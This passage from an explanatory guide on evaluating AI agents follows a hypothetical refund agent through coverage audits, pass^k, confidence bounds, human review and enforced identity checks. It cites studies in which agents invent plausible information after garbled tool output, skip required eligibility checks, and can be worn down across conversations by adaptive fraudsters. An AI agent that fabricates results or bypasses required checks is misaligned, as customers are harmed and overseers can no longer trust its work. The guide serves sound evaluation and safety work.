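A team can also try to list the ways an agent could do harm, then check how many its tests cover. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, automated this with a system called SafeAudit. It first asks a language model to list realistic sequences of tool calls and work out how each could end badly. For example, the agent might silently choose between several search results, use outdated information, or fail to confirm that an action worked. SafeAudit then turns each pattern into concrete cases with different users and levels of detail.

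Most users in these cases are not malicious. In one, a user asks an agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes a possibly fraudulent link from another one.

Chen and colleagues used these cases to look for gaps in three published safety benchmarks, in four steps:

1. A language model turns each unsafe case in the benchmark into a short rule, such as a requirement to confirm the recipient before paying.
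2. The researchers reduce the rules to a small set that still covers the benchmark.
3. They add the rules to the agent's instructions and run the agent on SafeAudit's cases.
4. They count the cases in which the agent still behaves unsafely, and divide by the total number of cases.

The result is the uncovered rate. If the agent behaves unsafely despite the rules, the benchmark presumably didn't include that kind of danger.

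Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviour, but the share missed in their tests ranged from 5.6% to 78% across 12 environments and three older models, with 500 cases per environment. The share was below 20% in every result for one benchmark, AgentHarm.

The rate also depends on the agent. In the email environment of another benchmark, it was 9.8% for GPT-5 and 45% for Qwen3-32B. Both models ran on the same benchmark, so much of the difference must come from how well each model follows the rules or avoids danger without them. An LLM judge labelled most of the runs. It was 91.5% accurate in earlier tests, so some of GPT-5's unsafe cases could be grading errors.

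As SafeAudit generated more cases, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. The levelling off may only mean that the language model had stopped producing new kinds of danger, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found them all. The method is still a good source of cases. For the refund agent, it might produce a case where an order changes after the agent looks it up, or one where a refund message is so unclear that the agent pays again.

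### No accepted standard for enough coverage

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent's tests are adequate. Teams rely on their own judgement, for example by sampling trajectories, grouping similar requests or setting an acceptable failure rate.

The refund agent shows why one percentage can't fill this gap. The same 200 cases cover 100% of its tools, 95% of the pairs in its grid, 81% of the combinations and, by AgentAssay's formula, 56% of the states. A team could look thorough by reporting the first figure. A list of what the tests leave out, such as the shop's three empty combinations, is more useful.

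Even full coverage would not show that the agent behaves correctly. Coverage only records what happened in the tests, so a grader still has to decide whether it was right. The kettle run belongs to the best-covered combination in the shop's grid, with 74 cases, yet the agent skipped an eligibility check that an end-state grader would miss. Each combination would also need repeated runs.

Planting faults in the agent is a more direct test of a case set. Bhardwaj suggests changing one part of an agent at a time, such as removing an instruction or a tool, and checking whether the test results change by more than chance would explain. The shop could delete the sentence that requires an eligibility check and rerun its cases. If the agent then skipped the check much more often but the reported success rate stayed the same, the tests would be unable to detect that fault.

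### Changed conditions

Real requests and systems vary in ways that a tidy test environment doesn't. To test for this, a team can change the conditions in an existing case and check whether the agent still does the right thing.

| Change | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | The customer describes the cracked kettle in a long email full of spelling mistakes | One refund of $42, after an eligibility check |
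| Failing tool | The refund tool pays the money but times out before confirming | One refund, not two |
| Incomplete answer | The eligibility tool returns only half its usual response | No refund until the agent gets a clear answer, or an escalation |
| Altered data format | The order page gives the price as 4200 cents instead of $42.00 | One refund of $42 |

Bhardwaj calls the expected relationship between the original and the changed case a metamorphic relation. It saves work because the team can reuse the original answer. But a small change in wording can alter the correct answer. "The kettle arrived cracked" describes damage in delivery, while "the kettle is cracked" could describe damage the customer caused a week later. Someone should check that each new version still means the same thing as the original.

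The team also has to compare pass rates over repeated runs. If the agent passes the original case five times out of five and the reworded one four times out of five, the difference could easily be chance.

Tests with failing tools need graders that check what the agent says. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools in their airline example return an error or a garbled response. The agent passed all four tests because it called the right tool, didn't crash, gave a substantial reply and didn't show the customer the raw error. But after some of the garbled responses, it invented plausible information, and the checks accepted it.

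Few developers test these conditions. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, speed and resilience. Most of those tested security, and far fewer tested what happens when a service is slow or unavailable. Rabanser and colleagues include changed conditions in their measure of reliability.

The shop can estimate from its system records how often its tools time out. If a tool times out in one request in 500, timeout cases should have a weight of 1/500 in the success rate. A double payment after a timeout would still be worth fixing before release, because the shop now knows how to reproduce it.

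## How many runs are enough

The refund agent succeeded in 890 of its 1,000 runs and never paid the wrong person. The shop requires a success rate of at least 87% and a rate of refunds to the wrong person of at most 0.1%. Even with accurate graders and well-chosen cases, whether these results show that the agent meets both requirements depends on how much independent evidence the 1,000 runs provide.

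### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The shop ran each case five times, so it can see how its 110 failed runs are spread over the 200 cases.

| Successful runs out of five | Cases | Cases expected if every run had the same 89% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 112 |
| 4 | 30 | 69 |
| 3 | 6 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |

Two measures summarise a table like this. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs of a case succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. For the refund agent, pass^5 is 74% (148 of 200 cases) and pass@5 is 96% (192 of 200).

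If k is smaller than the number of runs, the team averages over every possible choice of k runs:

pass^k = average over all cases of C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here m is the number of runs per case, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a case succeeds in four of five runs, there are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of those ways leave out the failed run, so the case contributes 0.4 to pass^3. The refund agent's pass^3 is 80%.

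Cubing the case's success rate gives the wrong answer, 0.8³ = 0.51 instead of 0.4. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this method overestimates pass^k on average. Raising the overall success rate to the fifth power is also wrong. It gives 0.89⁵ = 56%, far below the true 74%, because the failures cluster in a few cases. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time. That calculation is right for a single task, but not for a success rate averaged over tasks of different difficulty.

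Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a program that proposes several solutions, and pass^k for agents whose customers expect the same behaviour every time. The two scores can differ widely. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 14 in all three.

Pass@k can also hide an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu at Microsoft compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on 507 simulated business tasks. The average success rate rose by between 4 and 15 percentage points in all five business areas, but pass@5 did not differ significantly and pass@20 was almost identical. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

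The shop's customers mostly ask once, so its 87% bar applies to the single-run success rate. The table still helps the developers, because it shows that 40 of the 110 failed runs come from eight cases that always fail.

### The lowest success rate that fits the results

The agent meets the 87% bar only if the lowest true success rate that fits the results is at least 87%. The standard way to calculate that lowest rate, the Clopper-Pearson method, finds the rate at which 890 or more successes would occur 5% of the time. That rate is 87.2%, and at any lower rate a result this good would be rarer.

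A common approximation needs only a calculator:

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.89 and n = 1,000, the lower bound is 87.4%. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the estimate. The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

By either calculation the agent clears the 87% bar, though narrowly. But both assume 1,000 independent runs, and the shop doesn't have them.

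### Why five runs of one case are not five cases

If the agent misreads the policy on gift cards, it will probably fail a gift-card case in all five runs, and the fifth failure adds little to what the first one showed. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results of repeated runs on the same case are. It is 0 if every case has the same chance of success, and 1 if each case either always passes or always fails.

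The shop can estimate ρ from its table in three steps:

1. For each case, calculate p × (1 − p) × 5/4, where p is the case's share of successful runs. The average over all cases, 0.049, measures how much runs of the same case differ.
2. Calculate the variance of the 200 shares, which is 0.059, and subtract a fifth of the first figure, because that much comes from having only five runs per case. The result, 0.049, measures how much the cases themselves differ.
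3. Divide the variation between cases by the total: 0.049 ÷ (0.049 + 0.049) = 0.5.

The correlation then gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 333

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against putting this number into the Clopper-Pearson method, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The approximate formula with n = 333 gives a lower bound of 86.2%, so the agent misses the 87% bar. Its behaviour hasn't changed, but the shop has less evidence than the number of runs suggested.

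The shop can check this without estimating ρ by treating each case's share of successful runs as one observation. Dividing the standard deviation of the 200 shares, 0.243, by √200 gives a standard error of 0.0172, and the bound is again 86.2%. This method still treats the cases as a random sample of requests, although the shop included some of them on purpose.

Milletarì and Kundu distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse in this calculation. If the shop wanted to know only how well the agent handles these 200 cases, the differences between cases wouldn't matter, and the lower bound would be 87.8%. But the release claim is about next month's requests, which will include cases outside the 200. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error of 0.025 when they treated all 400 runs as independent and 0.073 when they accounted for the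 grouping of runs by task.

#### How strong the correlation is in practice

The shop's value of 0.5 is near the middle of the range researchers have measured. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly 6.6% of the time. GPT-5 reached 0.63 on those questions and about 0.75 or more on the easier ones.

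Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each, and found a median correlation of 0.744 between runs on the same problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on four out of five problems. The study tested single answers rather than agents, and it used a low temperature, which tends to make runs alike. Because of the correlation, treating the runs as independent made the margins of error about half as wide as they should be for new problems. After correcting for this, the researchers could no longer separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard.

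Teams often get this wrong, and published advice doesn't always help. Mustahsan and colleagues explain that runs of one task depend on each other, but their formula for the margin of error divides by the total number of runs, as if the runs were independent. For the refund agent, that formula would give the reassuring 87.4%.

The same confusion can affect a safety report. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card counts prompts, but users receive responses, and it doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful.

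#### More runs or more cases

As the number of runs per case (m) grows, the effective sample size of a single case approaches 1 ÷ ρ but never exceeds it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows this for LLM judges that grade the same item repeatedly, where ten verdicts on one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, each of the shop's cases counts as at most two independent runs, so 200 cases count as at most 400. Even with 400 independent runs, the lower bound would be 86.4%, so the shop could not meet its bar by running the same 200 cases more times.

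It needs more cases. If running the agent were the only cost, the best plan would be one run of each of 1,000 different cases. But somebody has to write each case and work out the right answer. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per case:

runs per case = √((variation within cases ÷ variation between cases) × (cost of a case ÷ cost of a run))

For the refund agent, results vary as much between runs of the same case as between cases. If a case costs $20 to write and a run costs $0.80, the best number of runs per case is √(20/0.80) = 5, which is what the shop used. If a case cost $3.20 to write, the best number would be two. A team also needs to run some cases at least twice to estimate ρ.

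If the agent's true success rate is 89%, its observed rate will fall below 89% by chance about half the time. A test with about 400 cases and five runs of each needs an observed rate of 89% to put the lower bound at 87%, so the agent would fail that test about as often as it passed. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the shop should have planned for about 910 cases. At the same prices, that would cost about $22,000, compared with $4,800 for the test it ran.

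The cost of testing depends heavily on how close the agent's true success rate is to the release threshold. An agent with a true rate of 92% could pass with far fewer cases, so the money for extra cases may be better spent on fixing the skipped eligibility checks first.

### When nothing went wrong

The agent never refunded the wrong person, but an agent that does so once in 5,000 requests would probably also get through 1,000 runs without a mistake. If the true rate of a failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that still fits a clean result:

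upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation is called the rule of three. It is accurate for large n and too pessimistic for small n.

| What counts as a trial | Clean trials | Highest failure rate that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Every run, as if independent | 1,000 | 0.30% of requests |
| Every case | 200 | 1.5% of requests |
| Every case about another customer's order | 12 | 22% of such requests |
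| What the 0.1% bar requires | 2,995 | 0.10% of requests |

The shop saw no failures, so it can't estimate how strongly wrong-person refunds would cluster within cases, and the cautious choice is to count cases. But even the lowest figure in the table is three times the permitted limit.

The 12 cases are the most informative, but passing all of them is weak evidence. An agent that paid the wrong person on one in five such requests would pass all 12 about 7% of the time. A pass doesn't count if the agent never found the order, and the empty combinations in the shop's grid remain untested.

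#### Testing the dangerous requests directly

The shop may not need to write 2,995 ordinary cases. Suppose its logs show that 2% of requests concern another customer's order, and that the mistake can happen only there. The agent could then fail on 5% of those requests and still stay within 0.1% overall. Showing that it stays within 5% takes 59 independent cases of such requests, all without the mistake. If such requests made up less than about 0.45% of all requests, the 12 cases would already be enough. The shop would need evidence both that the share is 2% and that the mistake can't happen in other ways, for example when two customers have the same name.

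The extra cases also have to differ in substance. Kaur notes that testers often produce large test sets by varying a few templates. With 25 variations of each template and a correlation of only 0.1 between variations of the same template, a test set provides about as much evidence as a set of independent cases 29% of its size.

Requiring zero failures in 2,995 cases is a strict test, even for an agent within the 0.1% limit. An agent that pays the wrong person in 0.05% of requests, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it would pass 74% of the time. To allow one failure and still support the 0.1% claim, the shop would need roughly 4,700 cases. Much lower limits quickly become impractical to test. The largest of eight public safety test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, too few to support a limit of 0.1%. A rule in the refund tool that rejects any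 payment unless the order belongs to the person making the request would be cheaper than running thousands of cases.

A clean result also doesn't show how the agent will handle requests unlike those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and Kaur notes that the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, since that is their purpose.

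### Varying the conditions as well as repeating the run

Five runs under identical conditions measure only one kind of unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group, divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats.
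- Predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

Rabanser and colleagues split the four dimensions into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an audit for errors. The researchers also tested five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

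Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often solved a task in one run but failed it in another. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

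Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some lost much of their accuracy when a request was reworded. The newest models estimated their overall chances of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong. A shop would need that ability to escalate the right requests. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

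Their measure of consistency is simple enough for the shop to use. For each case, it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A case that always passes scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the measure ignores accuracy by design. The refund agent averages 0.84. With only five runs, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents: one that succeeded at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2.

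The study has other limits. It used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each model in only one type of agent software per benchmark. Language models judged the safety violations. The temperature was 0 wherever the supplier allowed it, so agents may be less consistent at the settings people normally use. The τ-bench results are also imprecise. If ρ is 0.5, five runs of 26 tasks give as much information as about 43 independent runs, and an 80% success rate has a margin of about 12 points either way. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy rests on the pattern across 15 models, so it is better supported than any comparison between two of them.

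### Comparing a new version with the old one

Suppose the shop rewrites the agent's instructions to stress the eligibility check. It runs the old and new versions once each on the same 200 cases. The old version passes 178 and the new one passes 186, a gain of four percentage points that looks worthwhile.

Because both versions faced the same cases, the shop can ignore those where they did equally well. Both passed 170 cases and both failed six. The new version alone passed 16, and the old version alone passed eight. If the versions were equally good, these 24 disagreements would fall either way like coin tosses. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for this situation:

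(|16 − 8| − 1)² ÷ (16 + 8) = 2.04

The result is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so the shop can't yet tell the versions apart. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

With several runs of each case, the shop should calculate each version's success rate on every case and take the difference, which leaves one number per case. It can then draw 200 cases at random from its own set, allowing repeats, and average their differences. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of those averages is a margin of error for the gain. This method, the paired bootstrap, removes the effect of difficult cases, because a difficult case usually lowers both versions' scores.

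Looking at individual cases also shows where a gain comes from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one setup led by 0.054 on average. It won one task by 0.300, which added 0.060 to the average, more than the entire average lead.

An average gain can hide cases that got worse. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the extra training raised the success rate on 291 of the 507 tasks and lowered it on 126. Many of those changes were small enough to be chance, but about a third of the tasks changed by more than chance would easily explain. The shop would want to read any such case that got worse before it replaced a working agent.

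Detecting a small improvement reliably takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many a team needs on a 500-task programming benchmark. With typical variation between runs, detecting a gain of two points takes nine complete runs for each version, and a gain of one point takes 36. The calculation accounts only for chance variation between runs, so a team that follows it can tell whether a version is better on those 500 tasks, but not whether it would be better on others.

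### Why the best of many versions scores too high

Developers usually try many versions and keep the one with the highest score. Each score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, so picking the highest selects for both. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one unchanged agent ten times on the same tasks. Its average score was 22.3%, and its best was 25.2%. A team that had treated the ten runs as ten versions would have reported an improvement of almost three points that was due only to chance.

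The refund agent would show the same effect. If the shop ran ten versions once each on the 200 cases, and all ten were exactly as good as the current one, the highest score would average about 91.4% instead of 89%.

The remedy is to choose the version using one set of runs and measure it on another. Fresh runs of the same cases correct for a version that scored well by chance, but not for one that happens to suit those particular cases, so a release test also needs held-out cases.

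Repeating the final test until the agent passes is the same mistake. An agent exactly at the bar has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a single test, but a 14% chance of wrongly passing at least one of three independent tests. The shop missed its 87% bar. If it tests more cases, it should choose the number in advance and calculate the bound from the new cases alone, rather than adding cases until the bound rises above 87%.

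### Starting from the middle of a task

Some situations are too rare to test by running whole tasks, such as refund requests for goods that the shop has already replaced. The shop could save the state of a run just after the agent has read the policy, with a replacement already on its way, and start 100 runs from there. Every run then tests the risky decision, whether to check eligibility before paying. The shop can use these runs to estimate how often the agent errs once it reaches that point. To estimate how many customers the agent would overpay, the shop also needs to know how often real requests get there.

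Saved states are also useful for testing how well an agent recovers from a mistake. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 12 saved states from failed command-line tasks and tried three remedies from each: retrying, checking the result, or handing over to another agent. They ran every combination eight times with each of three versions of GPT-5.6, for 864 runs. They used half of the runs to choose the best remedy and the other half to measure how well it worked.

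For one version, GPT-5.6 Luna, the two halves agreed on the best remedy in 85.4% of comparisons when each remedy had one run per comparison. They agreed because every remedy had failed in both halves, which left all the remedies tied for best. The chosen remedy succeeded in only 1.4% of the held-out runs. Over half of the 864 runs ended because the model hadn't followed the test's own procedure, so the success rates are weak evidence about recovery in general. Even so, a team should publish how often the best option succeeds along with which option won.

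Xu and colleagues also estimated how many runs it takes to be sure which remedy is best. When two remedies were 40 points apart, 128 runs of each were nearly always enough, but when the gap was six points, even 512 runs of each almost never were. Their method is cautious, so a less strict test would need fewer runs.

#### What a clean record says about many attempts

Intermediate states are especially important for tests of dangerous abilities, where the task has several stages and nobody expects the agent to finish. The evaluator prepares a starting state for each stage and tests each stage separately. Failing every run doesn't rule out success in real use, where the agent might get many attempts.

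Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the meaning of a clean record, here one with no successes, depends on what the agent loses when it fails. They reanalysed a published evaluation of Gemini 1.0 models on a four-stage task, in which the agent had failed all ten attempts at each stage. They asked how many attempts, each a single try at one stage, the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

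If the success rate is the same at every stage, the highest rate that fits 40 failures is 8.8%. The answer then depends on what happens after a failure:

- **A failure sends the agent back to the start.** It needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. In 169 attempts, such a streak could begin at 166 different points, and 166 × 0.00006 is about 1%. The record supports a limit of 169 attempts.
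- **The agent keeps every stage it has completed.** It needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. Ten attempts give a chance of about 0.8%, and 11 push it above 1%. The record supports a limit of 10 attempts.

The same 40 failures therefore justify a claim almost 17 times as strong in one setting as in the other. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the number of clean test runs needed also depends on the setting. Under a full reset, it grows slowly with the number of attempts allowed. If the agent keeps its progress, it grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

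This matters even for ordinary agents. Suppose a stranger wants the refund agent to pay out on somebody else's order. If each conversation starts afresh, the stranger has to get past every obstacle in a single conversation. If the agent saves notes, such as "identity confirmed", and reads them the next time, the stranger can get past one obstacle per conversation. A shop that adds memory to its agent should redo this calculation even if every test still passes.

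The calculation assumes that the agent has no shortcut around a stage, and that it is never more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than from the prepared state. The clean record can't test either assumption. The second may not hold if the agent learns something useful on its way to a stage or finds a different way in. An agent that learns from its failures would also break it. The paper cites research by Højmark and colleagues in which estimates built from separate stages were lower than the success rate on the complete task.

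### Opponents who keep trying

Pass@k also applies to attacks. If a trick fools the refund agent in 1% of attempts, a fraudster who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The average failure rate per request doesn't show this risk, because most customers ask only once while a fraudster tries repeatedly.

Fraudsters also change their approach after each refusal, so their attempts are not independent draws from the shop's test cases. Kaur makes the same point about testers who imitate fraudsters. An expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one in response to the last, has completed one trial, not 100. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what was learned in the first.

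None of the bounds from testing hold against an attacker who adapts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that an attacker who waits until the agent has passed its tests before attacking can defeat any test that ends at release.

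## Human review, staged release and monitoring

The shop can't yet justify letting the refund agent work alone, because its test results narrowly miss the 87% bar and can't support the 0.1% limit on refunds to the wrong person. The shop could write several hundred more test cases, or it could change what it releases. The released system includes the agent's permissions and the people who check its work, and the shop can improve both without changing the agent. The release claim currently says that nobody reviews a refund before it goes out, so adding reviewers means rewriting that line and collecting evidence for the new version.

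### Finding the cheapest review policy that works

A review policy is a rule for deciding which of an agent's results go to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a method from the company Scale AI for choosing one. They call it Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), and it has four steps:

1. The team writes a success rule, which may cover the agent's steps as well as its answer, and runs the agent on representative cases.
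2. It splits the cases at random into a development set and a held-out set. On the development set, it looks for the cheapest review policy that reaches the target success rate.
3. It freezes that policy.
4. It applies the frozen policy to the held-out set. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on the success rate reaches the target.

If the policy fails, the team can't adjust it and try the same held-out cases again. The success rate in these steps is that of the agent and the reviewers together:

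combined success rate = share accepted × success rate of accepted work + share reviewed × success rate of reviewed work

If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one that sends the least work to people.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on audits of hospital records. In one case, the agent has to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and gives its confidence as a percentage. The hospital would accept audits at or above some confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. The threshold is applied after the agent has finished, so the researchers could try every threshold on the same saved runs. They ran 16 systems on 750 cases each, used 375 cases to choose the thresholds and held out the other 375. A run counted as a success if its answer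 matched the reference answer.

The table shows four of the systems at a target of 76%. The first column of figures comes from the development set and the others from the held-out set.

| System | Success rate alone | Share reviewed | Combined success rate | Lower bound | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
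| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by one case out of 375. But GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review, because its confidence was less useful for identifying its mistakes. When a correct audit was paired with a wrong one from the same model, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

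The size of that gap is less certain than it looks. Each system outputs only a limited set of confidence values, and the hospital can set its threshold only at those values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and no threshold short of full review reached the target on the development set. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also overshot it, by 7 and 10 points, so part of the difference between them may come from which thresholds were available. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

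#### The safety margin

These thresholds include a safety margin, so a policy had to reach 81% on the development set to qualify at 76%. A threshold that only just reaches the target on the development set has probably done so partly by luck. The held-out test is also stricter, because the lower bound has to reach the target, and it is always below the estimate.

The researchers repeated the exercise for 31 targets and all 16 systems, which made 496 policies. The margin raised the share that qualified from 46% to 95%, though the 95% includes policies that send every case to a clinician. The margin also requires extra review, and five points isn't always enough. GLM-5.2 reached the target on the held-out set, but its lower bound fell short. Even perfect clinicians couldn't have raised the bound to the target, because they would have seen only 10.9% of its audits. It would have needed a margin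 of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised its review share to 32%.

#### The assumption about reviewers

No clinician reviewed any of these audits. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases sent to them right, whichever cases those were. Many of the results depend on that assumption. Under it, no policy can do better than 90%, however good the agent. Across the 496 policies, the average share of work sent to review was 53% under this assumption, 76% if clinicians were right 80% of the time, and 39% if they were always right.

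Reviewers might well do worse than 90%, since the cases an agent is unsure of are probably the hard ones. The method therefore also calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5's policy and 81% for GPT-5.4's. A hospital could compare its clinicians' accuracy with those figures before relying on either system.

There are good reasons to check whether human review helps. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also cite research on reviewers who rely too heavily on AI suggestions.

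### Reviewing the refund agent's least certain runs

At the end of each of its 1,000 test runs, the refund agent rated its confidence that it had handled the request correctly. The shop is considering having a person review the 20% of requests with the lowest confidence.

| Agent's confidence | Runs | Faulty runs | Success rate without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 200 | 66 | 67% |
| The rest | 800 | 44 | 94.5% |

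A random fifth of the runs would have included about 22 of the 110 faulty ones, so choosing runs by the agent's confidence finds about three times as many faulty runs per review. If the reviewers corrected all 66 faulty runs they saw, the success rate over the 1,000 runs would be 95.6%. If they caught and corrected 80% of them, or about 53, it would be about 94.3%.

Reviewers can also overrule the agent when it is right. If they caught 80% of the faults but wrongly overruled it in 5% of the 134 faultless runs in their queue, they would turn about seven successes into failures, and the success rate would fall to 93.6%.

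Review has to happen before the shop pays, so the shop would need to hold each payment, and the agent's last message, until the request clears the threshold or a reviewer approves it. Reviewers also need to see the tool calls. In 50 of the 110 faulty runs, the agent skipped the eligibility check, and a reviewer who sees only "$42 for a cracked kettle" will approve them. Two-thirds of the queue is faultless, so it is tempting for reviewers to approve everything. The shop can measure how often they approve faulty runs by adding runs with planted faults to the queue, as it did to check its LLM judge.

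At 10,000 requests a month, the policy sends 2,000 to reviewers. If each takes two minutes, that is about 67 hours of work. If reviewers caught 80% of the faults in the requests they reviewed, the number of faulty requests would fall from about 1,100 a month to about 570. About 440 of those would be requests the agent was confident about, which nobody would review.

The 94.3% is not yet evidence for the release claim. The shop chose the threshold after seeing where the faulty runs were, so the 66 may be partly luck, and it guessed the 80%. The shop needs to test fresh cases, with the threshold fixed beforehand and real reviewers working the queue. The test can be small because the expected rate is now well above the bar. If the true combined rate is 94.3%, running about 120 cases once each would give a better than 80% chance of putting the lower bound above 87%. Without review, the shop would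 have needed about 910 cases run five times each.

### An identity check that the agent can't skip

Human review does little to keep refunds to the wrong person within the 0.1% limit. An agent may mistake a stranger for the customer with high confidence, and since no test run contained such a refund, the shop can't tell whether its reviewers would notice one. The shop can check the recipient in the refund tool's code instead.

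When a request arrives, the shop's system records which customer account it came from, using a login or a confirmed email address. When the agent calls the tool to refund an order, the code looks up which account placed it. The code issues the refund only if the two accounts match, and otherwise returns an error and logs the attempt. The account number must come from the shop's system, not the agent, because an agent that had confused two customers would give the tool the wrong one.

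Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. Procedures should be enforced through permissions and gates that the agent cannot waive.

With the check in place, the shop's claim about wrong payments depends mostly on ordinary software, which gives the same answer every time. The team can call the tool directly for each of the eight combinations in its grid that involve another customer's order, including the three that its test cases missed. That takes an afternoon. Without the check, the 0.1% limit would require 2,995 clean cases. The agent never paid the wrong person in its 1,000 runs, so the check would not have stopped any of those payments, and the results are still valid.

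Some risk remains, because a thief may have taken over the customer's email account, or a colleague may pay the wrong person after reading a mistaken summary from the agent. The code will also block honest customers who ordered as guests or write from a new email address, and staff will have to handle those requests.

The shop could also have the tool refuse any order that the eligibility tool hasn't approved. This would have caught all 50 skipped checks, but the agent would then have received an error, and no test shows whether it would have run the check, given up or looked for another way to pay. The shop needs new runs before it can count on the higher success rate.

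### From test cases to real requests

Even fresh test cases are the shop's best guess at what customers will write. A staged release tests the agent on real requests while limiting how many customers its mistakes can affect.

| Stage | What the shop does | What it can show | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside staff, without effect | Staff handle every request, and the agent works on a copy with payments switched off | Whether real requests resemble the test cases, and how often people ask about someone else's order | The agent succeeds clearly less often than in the tests |
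| Small share | The agent handles a random 5% of requests | How customers respond to the agent, and faults that are fairly common | Any refund to the wrong person, or a success rate clearly below 87% |
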